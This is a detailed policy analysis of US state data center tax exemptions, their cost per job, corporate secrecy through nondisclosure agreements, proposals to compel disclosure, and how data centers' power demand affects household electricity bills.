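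The cost per job depends just as much on the number of workers, and one worker per megawatt is probably much too high for a site this large. If a gigawatt site had one worker for every three megawatts, the exemption on GPUs alone would cost $2.8 million per job. At one for every nine, the ratio that Meta's original promise implies for its enlarged Louisiana campus, it would cost $8.4 million per job.

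Replacing GPUs adds to the total. VEDP's research found that five years is still the rule of thumb for replacing data center equipment, though more companies are keeping it longer. McKinsey's cost model assumes operators replace AI chips every four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). A site that replaced its GPUs every five years would buy them four times over 20 years, and at constant prices the exemption would be worth $3.7 billion, or $3.7 million per job. A four-year cycle would raise it to $4.7 billion. Both totals assume the exemption lasts all 20 years. Under the standard rules, a Virginia site that opened in 2027 and replaced its chips in 2032 would get the exemption on two rounds of purchases.

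A long-lasting job is worth more than a temporary one, so the cost per job-year is a better measure than the cost per job. If the chips last five years, the first $936 million covers 5,000 job-years, or about $187,000 for each. Data center workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, so the state would give up nearly twice what the worker earns. This calculation counts jobs as the only benefit, although a state also collects other taxes from the site.

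### Sales tax compared with property tax

A developer pays sales tax on the full price of equipment when buying it. Developers pay property tax in smaller yearly amounts, and the tax on land and buildings applies to a much smaller part of the investment. In Virginia, land, site work and buildings made up about 30 percent of the companies' spending in fiscal 2025.

The land and buildings at the $40 billion site would be worth about $11.8 billion. At a property tax rate of 1 percent, the owner would owe $118 million a year. A full exemption for 10 years would save nearly $1.2 billion, and a 50 percent cut would save $590 million. Over the same period, the sales tax exemption on GPUs would save about $1.9 billion if the company replaced them once. The senators' claim therefore looks right for the tax on land and buildings, the property tax most people know.

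It is less secure for the property tax that many counties charge on business equipment. This tax can account for more than 20 percent of a data center's total tax burden, including federal tax, according to *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025), a December study for the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes. The AI Now Institute reports that Prince William County, Virginia, raised its rate on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value.

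At $3.70 per $100 of value, the county's equipment tax on $15.6 billion of GPUs could exceed the sales tax. If the county valued the GPUs at their purchase price in the first year and reduced the value evenly over five years, the owner would pay about $1.7 billion in total. If the county used half those values, the owner would pay about $870 million, slightly less than the $936 million in sales tax. A county that waived the whole equipment tax could therefore give a developer as much as the state does by waiving the sales tax. The investigators were right to say only that the sales tax exemption "may" be the largest benefit.

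Local governments have less control over the sales tax. The AI Now Institute points out that state exemptions can also waive the local share. Georgia's does, according to a study published by the State of Georgia. A county there can lose sales tax revenue because of a decision by the state legislature.

### What Virginia and Texas have given up

Virginia has the best figures, because a 2021 law requires every company that uses the exemption to report its jobs, investment and tax savings each year. The companies said they saved $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, an increase of 50 percent. State officials did not check the numbers independently. Bahar and Wright give a lower cost for fiscal 2025, $1.6 billion, probably because they left out the local share.

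The companies added 1,610 jobs in fiscal 2025 and saved $1.2 million in tax for each one. That figure overstates the cost per job, since some of the purchases were replacements that helped keep existing jobs. Dividing the savings by all 9,395 jobs at the participating companies gives about $207,000 per job for the year. This is close to the worked example's $187,000 per job-year for a site with one worker per megawatt, so the example is a reasonable guide to what Virginia pays.

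Texas lawmakers underestimated the cost of their exemption. When they created it in 2013, they expected to lose at most $14 million in a two-year budget. According to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*, state projections now put the loss at more than $3 billion in the 2028–29 budget. That is over 200 times the original estimate. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in April, in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, that the state already gives up more than $1 billion a year, and they expected the program to become the most expensive of its kind in the country.

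Harvey Hilderbran, the former state representative who wrote the Texas law, told The Texas Tribune that he could not have guessed what the industry would become. In 2013, data centers were much smaller than they are now and mainly stored data for cloud services. Because Texas did not limit the total tax break, its cost rose with the price and number of computers that companies bought.

Illinois has had similar growth, from six projects with an exemption in 2020 to 27 by 2024, according to Good Jobs First figures cited in Fortune (2026). Good Jobs First also found that at least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, so nobody can calculate a reliable national total.

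The best-known estimate of subsidy per job, $1.95 million, comes from a 2016 Good Jobs First study of unusually large subsidy deals. It is probably the source of the AI Now Institute's statement that states pay "almost $2 million in tax breaks on average" for data center jobs. The estimate includes several kinds of tax breaks over many years, so it isn't directly comparable with Virginia's $207,000 for a single year. At that annual rate, Virginia would reach $1.95 million per job in a little over nine years.

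### Whether the exemption is a subsidy

The National Taxpayers Union argues that the exemption shouldn't be called a subsidy. Economists generally think a sales tax should fall on the final customer. If a state taxes a company's machines and then taxes what the company sells, the customer pays part of the tax twice. Most states exempt factory machinery for this reason, and only Nevada requires manufacturers to meet investment or job targets to qualify. Walczak makes the same argument about servers.

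The National Taxpayers Union argues that states made the exemption look like a reward by attaching job requirements to it. If the group is right, dividing the lost revenue by the number of jobs makes little sense, just as nobody judges a factory's exemption by how many people the factory employs.

This is a serious argument, but it is weaker where states exempt the servers and don't tax the cloud services that data centers sell, because then no one pays sales tax at either stage. Offices usually pay sales tax on their computers, so a data center that is treated like a factory still has an advantage over many other businesses. States have also defended the exemption for years by pointing to the jobs and investment it attracts, so it is fair to ask whether it attracts them at a reasonable price.

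### Would companies have built anyway?

The cost to the state depends on how many data centers would have come without the exemption. The state loses the full value of the exemption on those that would have come anyway, but it loses no sales tax on the rest, because it would never have collected any from them.

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it, mainly because other states were competing harder for data centers. A more recent JLARC analysis used a share as high as 100 percent, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation.

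VEDP used the 90 percent estimate to compare Virginia with and without the exemption. Its model covers the taxes that state and local governments can expect within five years from the investment and jobs of fiscal 2024 and 2025. With the exemption, governments collect $5.3 billion in other taxes and give up $3.2 billion in sales tax, which leaves $2.1 billion. Without it, a tenth of the data centers still come and pay all their taxes, including sales tax, which brings in about $860 million. In the model, the exemption therefore leaves state and local governments about $1.25 billion better off.

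That conclusion depends heavily on the 90 percent figure. If all the data centers had come without the exemption, governments would have collected about $8.6 billion. The exemption breaks even if about a quarter of the investment would have come without it. Georgia's auditors concluded that 70 percent of their state's data centers would have existed anyway. With that share in VEDP's model, Virginia would have collected about $6 billion without the exemption, so keeping it would have cost nearly $4 billion.

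| Share that would have come anyway | Revenue without the exemption | Revenue with it | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (JLARC's 2019 estimate) | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion | Gain of $1.25 billion |
| 25 percent | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | About zero |
| 70 percent (Georgia's auditors) | $6.0 billion | $2.1 billion | Loss of $3.9 billion |

Georgia's estimate may not fit Virginia, whose much larger market may be harder or easier to leave. But JLARC made its 2019 estimate before the AI boom. Companies now struggle to find enough electricity, and a site with available power may be worth more to them than a tax break. The exemption saved Virginia's companies about 4 percent of what they invested in fiscal 2025. A saving of that size could easily determine which of two equally good sites a company chooses, but it is less likely to persuade a company to wait years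 for a power connection in another state.

VEDP's model also favors the exemption by counting existing jobs as ones it helped save, on the assumption that a data center could become obsolete and close without new equipment. But VEDP notes that five years may be too short a period, because companies have good reason to keep using an expensive building.

Virginia's politicians disagree about how companies would respond to repeal. "This ain't going to slow this train down one iota," the Republican state senator Richard Stuart said, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers lobbied to keep the exemption, and a member warned of a "very big hit" to the economy, according to Diaz of the Associated Press. After the exemption survived, the developer Stack went ahead with a project in southern Virginia. Repeal would have endangered the investment and 2,500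 jobs, according to The Franklin News-Post's *With state budget blessed, Stack advances Southern Virginia project*. The timing fits that account, but a developer also has an interest in making a threat to leave sound credible.

### Who gains from competition between states

An exemption can attract a data center to one state without increasing the number in the country. If Virginia repealed its exemption and its neighbors kept theirs, some projects would probably move. If every state repealed at once, companies would have no cheaper state to move to, so they would pay more and might build somewhat less. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing the exemptions could raise costs by 7 percent or more. Most AI projects would probably survive that increase.

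The industry's best reply is that local governments gain even when the state loses. In VEDP's model, local governments receive $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion in other taxes, mainly from property taxes. The state receives $1.7 billion, or about 53 cents for every dollar of sales tax forgone. JLARC's 2025 review found a similar return of 48 cents per dollar in other state revenue, according to GMU CARE.

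Some counties have gained a lot of tax revenue under this arrangement. Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $733 million from data centers in fiscal 2023, a figure Scott attributes to Governor Youngkin. In DeKalb, Illinois, Meta's data center paid $31.5 million in local taxes.

Residents may also pay lower tax rates. A state working group looked at one property in East Wenatchee, which has a cluster of data centers (Washington Department of Revenue, 2025). The property tax rate there fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025, and the group attributed the decline to the value that data centers added. The annual tax on a house assessed at $400,000 in both years would have fallen by $800. Other new construction or rising property values could explain part of the drop in the rate.

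A county with many data centers can cut taxes or improve its schools, while residents elsewhere in the state share the loss of sales tax revenue and get little in return. A state could change this by sharing some of the local revenue or by taxing data centers in another way, as Virginia chose to do with a new tax in 2026.

### The states that changed course in 2026

Virginia's legislature spent months arguing over the exemption. The Senate wanted to end it on 1 January 2027, more than eight years early. Twenty-one Democrats and seven Republicans voted for the plan, according to Fortune. DLA Piper warned in *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026) that the House's budget proposal would also weaken the exemption, but House Democrats then pushed to keep it.

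The dispute was mostly among Democrats, who controlled both chambers and the governor's office. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, refused to put data center tax breaks ahead of "hard working Virginia families." House Speaker Don Scott defended the industry's union jobs, and Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that the state should honor its contracts with businesses, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Lucas first sought the full $1.9 billion a year, then lowered her demand to $1.6 billion. A special session on 23 April ended within hours without a deal, according to Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform*.

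The compromise kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour of electricity that data centers use. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* describes it as the first of its kind. The tax runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. The state can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund anything above that to the companies.

Even at its $600 million limit, the tax would recover less than a third of the $1.94 billion that companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. News From The States notes that the industry used about 5,050 megawatts in 2024. If data centers drew that much all year, they would owe about $490 million. Revenue would reach the limit at an average draw of about 6,200 megawatts. Beyond that, the industry as a whole would pay no more tax as it grew, so its effective rate would fall.

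A one-gigawatt site running at full power would owe about $96 million a year in electricity tax. It would take nearly 10 years to pay as much as it saved in sales tax on its first set of GPUs, and by then it would probably have replaced them at least once. The electricity tax has one advantage over the sales tax, which is that companies pay it when they run old equipment as well as new, so revenue does not depend on how often they buy chips.

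The settlement may not last. A legislative committee is due to recommend further changes on 15 December 2026. About 72 percent of Virginia voters opposed the exemption in a summer poll by Virginia Commonwealth University, according to GMU CARE.

Other states have also reconsidered their tax breaks. Bloomberg Tax found that 28 of the 38 states with data center tax breaks had considered cutting or ending them in 2026. Considering a bill is much easier than passing one, and several states made only limited changes:

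- Utah barred local governments from giving incentives to data centers of 100 megawatts or more, except in special development zones. The law does not target the state's own sales tax exemption.
- Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption, according to the National Taxpayers Union.
- Texas kept its exemption, but members of the state Senate's finance committee questioned in July whether it still benefits the state.

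Some of the changes started earlier. In 2025, Minnesota ended the sales tax exemption on electricity for its largest data centers but kept the one on computer equipment. Iowa limited its exemption for new data centers to 10 or 15 years. Georgia's legislature passed a two-year pause in 2024, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it. A state can appear to cut its tax breaks while keeping the part that matters most for AI, as Minnesota did. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site's electricity would cost about $526 million a year, and a 6 percent tax on it would be $32 million. The tax on the site's first GPUs would be almost 30 times as much.

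### Federal deductions and Meta's research credits

The October report is separate from two congressional inquiries into federal taxes. On 27 September 2026, Warren and fellow Democratic senators Tina Smith of Minnesota and Jeff Merkley of Oregon wrote to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They asked how much the companies had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 tax law, and how they had lobbied before it passed, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026). Blumenthal and Van Hollen, who worked on the October report, did not sign the letter.

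The 2025 law permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the year they start using it, rather than spreading the deduction over several years. This is called bonus depreciation.

Deducting the full cost of GPUs in the first year mostly delays a company's taxes. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, deducting $15.6 billion of GPUs cuts that year's tax by about $3.3 billion. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same amount in total, but only $655 million in the first year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, getting the money earlier would be worth about $300 million. A state sales tax exemption on the same chips is worth $936 million and doesn't raise the company's taxes later.

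The delay can still have a large effect on a single year's tax revenue. Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, though its profit hardly changed, according to Almazora. The senators noted that the company had spent $72 billion on capital projects, mostly for data centers and AI, and may have deducted much of this immediately.

The other inquiry, by a bipartisan group of House members, is into Meta's $6.6 billion in research tax credits. Wu (2026) reported it in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* on 15 October, a week after the senators released their findings, so the two are easy to confuse. A credit reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar, while a $6.6 billion deduction would save about $1.4 billion.

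Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed ending immediate federal tax deductions for AI data centers unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. The Tax Foundation objects that this would discourage investment and raise little revenue in the long run. A small long-run gain in revenue is to be expected, because the change would mainly affect when companies pay tax.

Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would go further and add a federal tax on data centers' gross receipts (total sales). For all but the largest companies, his plan would reduce the tax in proportion to the equipment they had before 2024. If a fifth of a data center's assets were that old, its tax would fall by a fifth (Wyden's white paper, Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Unlike repealing a state's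 exemption, a federal tax would not give companies a reason to move to another state.

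## What the companies keep secret, and who can make them disclose it

The senators asked how much data centers pay for electricity and how many people work in them permanently, but they mostly did not get these figures. They asked about electricity in their first letters and about staff later, so the companies' replies of January 2026 directly address only the electricity question.

### Refusals, partial answers and private briefings

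No company told the senators what rates it pays. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren said the companies had "refused to provide the information", but only some of the letters contain anything like a refusal.

| Company | Permanent headcount in the January letter | Electricity contracts and rates | Reason or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Vague total | No rates; mentions contracts of 10 years or more | No reason |
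| Google | None | No rates; some sites pay published prices | Confidentiality protects competition |
| Meta | Vague total | No rates; says it pays the full cost | No reason |
| Microsoft | "Hundreds" | No rates; refers to a report on its electricity use by region | Contracts, customer security and trade secrets |
| CoreWeave | "Hundreds" | No rates | Contract confidentiality; offered a briefing |
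| Digital Realty | Total for the whole industry | No rates; describes typical contract terms | No reason |
| Equinix | None | No rates; describes one 10-year agreement in Illinois | Customer confidentiality; offered confidential briefings |

Google was the most explicit, writing that regulators can review the prices in its confidential contracts. It also wrote that some of its data centers buy electricity under tariffs, the price schedules that utilities file publicly with state commissions. Anyone who knows which tariff applies to a site can look up the rate, so the secrecy mainly concerns sites where Google negotiated its own terms.

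Microsoft gave reasons for withholding the energy use of individual sites, but it did not explain why it left out its rates. Amazon, Meta and Digital Realty also left out their rates without refusing to give them, and wrote at length about paying their share instead. The senators learned no more than they would have from a refusal, and they had no stated reason to challenge.

CoreWeave may not have had all the contracts. It told the senators that for most of its capacity, the utility's agreement is with the company that operates the building. The senators would have to ask those landlords for the contracts, and the inquiry included only two large landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty.

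Equinix offered "aggregated, anonymized, and system-level information" and confidential briefings for the senators' staff. If the staff accepted, they may have learned things they could not publish. So if a figure is missing from the October report, a company did not necessarily refuse to provide it.

InternetUA does not name the companies that declined to give complete headcounts. Some companies offered a ratio of one worker per megawatt, but a town cannot use it to work out how many people have jobs at a site without knowing the site's power use. Microsoft, for one, was unwilling to give site-level energy figures.

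### How a project stays secret

The first secret is usually the buyer's name. Technology companies often hide behind a code name and let a developer deal with the local government, as critics and other developers told Levy and Huamani. A company can also sign contracts through a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal the parent company, such as Laidley LLC, Meta's subsidiary for its Louisiana campus.

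Officials need to know more than the public does because they must plan for roads, water and zoning. For years, data center builders have asked these officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before discussing a potential project, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Residents may then hear nothing until the project is on the agenda for a vote.

Nondisclosure agreements are common in some states. Wisconsin Public Radio counted five Wisconsin communities that had signed one for a possible data center, including Kenosha, which signed with Microsoft in May 2024. The city of Menomonie signed one and later put its project on hold. Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft’s pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026) quotes Clint Moses, the Republican who represents Menomonie in the state legislature, as saying Microsoft had realized that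 arriving "under darkness" does not work. Companies can evidently do without the agreements, since Microsoft has built a large AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, without signing one there.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren says that electricity contracts between data centers and utilities are also "almost always confidential". State regulators may see the full contract while the public sees a censored copy or none. Residents therefore cannot check a claim that a data center pays its full cost.

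Public records laws let anyone request government documents, but they generally allow agencies to withhold trade secrets. Records from Georgia show how much this exemption can cover. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes records that the Atlanta station obtained from local governments. One, an agreement with Douglas County's water and sewer authority, did not show even the company's name. A Google agreement with the same authority had page after page of redactions.

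Google was more forthcoming about that water authority when it wrote to the senators, saying it had funded a plant that treats about 30 percent of the authority's wastewater for use in Google's data center. Some of the redacted material may have been sensitive, such as the layout of pipes, but Google was willing to publicize the parts of the arrangement that reflected well on it.

An NDA stops officials from talking, while a trade-secret exemption lets them black out documents. A company that gives up NDAs can still ask a county to redact its records.

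### Project Blue in Arizona

Amazon's cloud business signed an NDA with Pima County, Arizona, on 1 March 2023 for a data center code-named Project Blue. The county needed the company's written consent to reveal even that the two were talking, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). The agreement exempted disclosures required by public records law.

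A developer, Beale Infrastructure, represented the project publicly. On 17 June 2025, more than two years after the NDA, the county's Board of Supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell about 290 acres of public land for the data center. Officials had not announced who would use it. The next month Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, found Amazon's name in a county memo from 2023.

By then the project needed another vote, because the developer wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the city could supply water. After crowded public meetings, the city council unanimously rejected the plan on 6 August 2025. Residents had learned Amazon's name about two weeks earlier, after the county had voted.

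The developer's forecast of about 180 permanent jobs was public by the time of the county's vote, but residents did not yet know which company would have to provide them, so they could not compare the forecast with Amazon's record elsewhere. Arizona's sales tax exemption for data center equipment has been in state law since 2013, so its terms were also public, but residents could not tell which company would benefit from it in Pima County.

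Project Blue is only one case, and secrecy may have hurt the developer as much as it helped. But the case suggests that NDAs mainly hide the buyer and the resources a project needs. Developers have good reason to announce a job forecast early, but the number of people who actually work at the site after it opens is usually not published.

### The companies' reasons

A landowner who learns that Amazon or Google wants a property will probably raise the price, so secrecy can save a company money while it is still buying, especially if it needs several adjoining parcels. A rival that knows where the company plans to build could also try to reserve the same land or electricity.

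Microsoft's statement of its new policy, *Putting communities first*, says the company used NDAs early in development to protect commercial information and deal with security. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports a less familiar argument, that secrecy helps developers avoid breaking insider trading rules. News of a project worth billions of dollars could move the share price of a developer or supplier, and an official who knew about the project before it was announced could trade on the information.

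These are reasonable grounds for keeping a project quiet for a few months, but most stop applying once the data center opens. By then the company has bought the land, reserved the electricity and announced the investment, so publishing a headcount cannot raise the price of the site or reveal the deal.

Competition is a slightly better reason to keep headcounts secret, since staffing is part of a data center's operating cost, though a small part. At Virginia's average pay of about $100,000, 100 workers would together earn about $10 million a year. A 100-megawatt site running at full power and paying six cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $53 million a year on electricity. A competitor could learn much more from the electricity rate than from the headcount, which it could estimate fairly well from its own data centers.

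Security could justify withholding the number of guards on each shift, but a total that combines guards, technicians and electricians would not reveal that number. Meta has publicized more than 300 permanent jobs at its Nebraska site, so it apparently did not think the figure put the site at risk. An exception might make sense for a building that serves intelligence agencies, but that would justify leaving out only a few sites.

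A data center operator may not know exactly how many people its contractors employ at a site, and a colocation landlord may know even less about its tenants' staff. This is the most convincing reason for an incomplete answer, though the companies did not give it in January. Such a company could still report the number of its own employees and estimate the rest, and none of the reasons justifies withholding both figures.

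### The retreat from nondisclosure agreements

The October report recorded the positions of the four largest companies on NDAs with local governments, but one of those positions was out of date within two weeks.

| Company | Position in the October report | Position by early December 2026 | What the change leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Would stop requiring NDAs | Ending existing agreements as well | NDAs for land purchases; trade secrets in public records |
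| Amazon | Had announced a similar policy | Says it has stopped | Whether officials are free from older agreements |
| Google | Did not agree to give them up | Says it has stopped | Whether officials are free from older agreements |
| Meta | Did not agree to give them up | Reviewing its use of them | No commitment or date |

Microsoft's policy is the most detailed. When the company announced it in March 2026, it said it would contact local governments around the world to end the NDAs still in force. However, Microsoft's lawyer Rima Alaily said the company would keep using NDAs when it buys land, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Microsoft also intends to keep trade secrets out of public records "where allowed by law", and gives building designs and security controls as examples. Those are sensible things to protect, but a headcount is neither, so under a strict reading of the policy Microsoft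 would have no reason to ask a county to hide one.

Amazon's change is less complete. Novaknown notes that Amazon has not said whether it released governments from NDAs they had already signed. The Pima County agreement lists an end date of 1 March 2028, 17 months after Amazon announced that it had stopped using NDAs. Levy and Huamani also report that the company said it had stopped, but Cooter (2026), in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, writes only that Amazon would "consider a moratorium" on them.

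Several people have a claim to some of the credit for the companies' promises. On 30 September 2026 Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, opened an inquiry into NDAs at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*, 2026). He asked about agreements that hide tax incentives and special exemptions from environmental and zoning laws. Amazon announced its new policy two days later. Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026) credits Raskin in its headline, and WSB-TV presents the promises as coming after its own reporting.

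Amazon had probably decided on its policy before Raskin's letter arrived, since two days is very little time for a company of its size to write one, and the policy was part of a larger package of commitments. Microsoft had acted six months earlier. Raskin and the senators may have had more influence on Google, which changed its position about three weeks after his letter and two weeks after their report. But the midterm elections were then less than two weeks away, and Google would otherwise have been the only one of the three largest cloud companies still asking officials for secrecy.

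Meta's review followed wide criticism of its secrecy over the Louisiana campus, according to Cooter, and does not commit the company to anything. On 7 December Raskin asked Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about NDAs for its data center projects in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi.

Even if these companies stopped using NDAs entirely, an independent developer could still negotiate with a county under its own NDA and bring in a technology company later. Amazon's or Google's promise would not obviously apply to an agreement that neither company signed.

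### Ways to compel disclosure

Ending an NDA lets officials talk, but it does not make a company count its workers or publish the result. That would take a legal requirement, and most current proposals concern electricity and water rather than jobs.

| Method | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reveal permanent jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | House Democrats can use it from January 2027 | Yes, if a committee asks and publishes the answer |
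| Energy Information Administration survey | Planned | Probably not |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Introduced in the House in October 2026 | No |
| State limits on NDAs | Stalled bill in Wisconsin; reported ban in Pennsylvania | Only figures that officials already have |
| Job reports tied to tax breaks | In force in Virginia | Yes, but the published figures are totals |

**Subpoenas.** Democrats won the House in November, and SEJ's *Raskin Digs Into Musk On Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) describes Raskin as the incoming chair of the Judiciary Committee. From January he will be able to back his letters with subpoenas. His inquiry concerns secrecy agreements, so he would have to widen it to get headcounts. It also leaves out Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, four of the seven companies the senators investigated.

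The House result gives the three senators no new powers, because a Senate subpoena depends on who controls the Senate. None of them was up for election, so all three will remain in office. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has broad authority to examine private companies. With a Democratic majority, he would be the natural choice to chair it and could demand the staffing figures that companies withheld. Otherwise, he would need Republican support.

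In March, Senator Blumenthal wrote to utility regulators in all 50 states, according to his office's *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech's Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*. He requested documents on any restrictions that keep the public from learning about data centers' energy use, water use and economic effects. Regulators are a sensible source for the electricity contracts because they review many of them, but they have little reason to collect headcounts.

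A subpoena is also a one-time tool. It could reveal what the seven companies knew about their staff in 2026, but a county could not use it to find out how many people work at a data center that opens in 2029. A committee may also agree to keep commercial information private, and the public might then see no more than it did in October.

The Energy Information Administration promised Senators Warren and Hawley a mandatory survey of data centers' energy use. The survey is to follow voluntary pilots that were due to end by 30 September 2026. Companies in the pilots had to report on only one of their data centers, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A mandatory survey could therefore greatly improve disclosure of electricity use.

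Federal law requires the agency to publish its plans and take public comments before it makes companies answer, so the process will take time. During the comment period, someone could ask the agency to add a question about staff numbers. The agency would probably object that employment is not its subject, but workers per megawatt would be easy to calculate if companies reported both staff and megawatts on the same form.

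**The Data Center Oversight Act.** Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced this bill on 29 October. It would make the same agency collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers, with fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that fail to report or give misleading answers. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, lists what companies would have to disclose:

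- who owns the data center
- how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that could reach other utility customers
- whether the owner signed NDAs with public officials
- whether union workers helped build it
- whether it is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park

The bill's only question about labor asks about unions, and it covers only construction. A company could comply fully without disclosing whether 50 or 500 people work at the site. The bill would help with the senators' complaint about secrecy by exposing NDAs, but it wouldn't address their complaint about jobs. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Vindman would have to reintroduce it, which would be a good opportunity to add a question about permanent staff.

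**State limits on NDAs.** Moses introduced a bill to ban data center NDAs in Wisconsin, but it stalled in the legislature. After Microsoft's announcement, he argued that the state still needed the ban because local officials could keep signing agreements with other companies. That is a good argument for a law over voluntary promises, since a ban would also cover developers and companies like Meta. The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) refers to a ban in Pennsylvania and a bipartisan bill in the US House.

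A ban would help residents before a vote, when they most need to know who is coming and what the project will use. It could also let officials discuss job forecasts that a company gave them privately. It would not help anyone check those forecasts later if nobody has reported how many people the project actually employs.

States have the most direct way to obtain job numbers because they can make reporting them a condition of a tax exemption. Virginia already collects yearly job figures from companies that use its exemption, but the published total combines dozens of sites and does not show which companies met their forecasts.

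Government agencies hold more detailed figures. Employers report their staff numbers to states for unemployment insurance, and large employers often break them down by workplace. The agencies use these reports for employment statistics but keep each employer's numbers confidential, so economists have to look for a data center's effect in county totals. Even if disclosed, the reports would not show everyone who works at a data center, because guards and electricians who work for contractors are listed under the contractor's name.

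A state could get the missing information by requiring companies that take the tax exemption to report on each site every year. They would list employees and full-time contractors separately, along with the site's power capacity. The reports would cost little to produce, since companies already need to know who is allowed into the building. The rule would miss data centers that don't use a tax break, but few large ones turn down an exemption worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In Missouri, it would let residents of Montgomery County check whether Amazon's $10 billion campus ever employed the 400 people the company announced.

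## Who pays for the new power supply

The senators also accuse the companies of misleading the public about what data centers cost. The companies say they pay for the electricity they use, which can be true even when a data center raises other customers' bills.

### How a new power plant gets onto household bills

A regulated utility usually pays for a new plant or power line first and then recovers the money from all consumers in the region, as the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in March. The state utility commission has to agree that the project was a reasonable expense. If it does, the utility's rates each year include part of the project's price and a return for investors on the part customers haven't yet paid off.

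Suppose a utility spends $600 million on a power plant and lines and recovers the money from customers over 30 years, with a 7 percent annual return on the unpaid balance. In the first year, customers owe $62 million, of which $20 million repays the original spending and $42 million is the utility's return. The return payment shrinks each year as customers pay down the balance.

Suppose the utility built all this for one data center. Its existing customers use 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $900 million, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center uses another billion kilowatt-hours, about what a 114-megawatt site would use running at full power all year. Serving it adds $120 million a year, made up of the $62 million for the plant and lines and $58 million for fuel and operation.

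The utility's costs are now $1.02 billion for 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the price rises to 10.2 cents. The data center pays $102 million, the same price per kilowatt-hour as everyone else, and its owner can truthfully say that it pays for all its electricity. But the other customers pay $18 million of the added cost. The $62 million for the plant and lines is the data center's but-for cost, because nobody would have needed them without the data center. The data center has paid for its fuel and operation, but only $44 million of the $62 million.

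The result depends on how much the utility has to build:

| Added yearly cost of serving the data center | Price for everyone | Data center pays | Other customers together | Household using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (mostly spare capacity) | 9.7 cents | $97 million | Save $27 million | Saves $31.50 |
| $100 million | 10 cents | $100 million | No change | No change |
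| $120 million (new plant and lines) | 10.2 cents | $102 million | Pay $18 million more | Pays $21 more |

Other customers gain if the data center costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the old average price, and lose if it costs more. Real rates are more complicated, partly because large users often pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, but this comparison still matters.

Google told the senators that it was paying for "100 percent of the electricity we use" and for the supply of its peak demand. Paying for peak demand goes further than paying for energy alone, because utilities build plants to meet the peak. But Google's statement doesn't settle who pays the extra cost if a new plant is more expensive than the old ones were.

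### Higher prices for existing power

A data center can also raise bills even if its utility builds nothing. PJM, the grid operator for the region from Illinois to North Carolina, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available when demand is highest. Every plant in an area generally gets the same price, so if data centers push the price up, other customers pay more even for plants that have been running for decades.

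Suppose the region needs 100 units of capacity at $50 each, and data centers raise demand to 110 units and the price to $80. The other customers' bill for their 100 units rises from $5,000 to $8,000, even though the data centers pay in full for their own 10.

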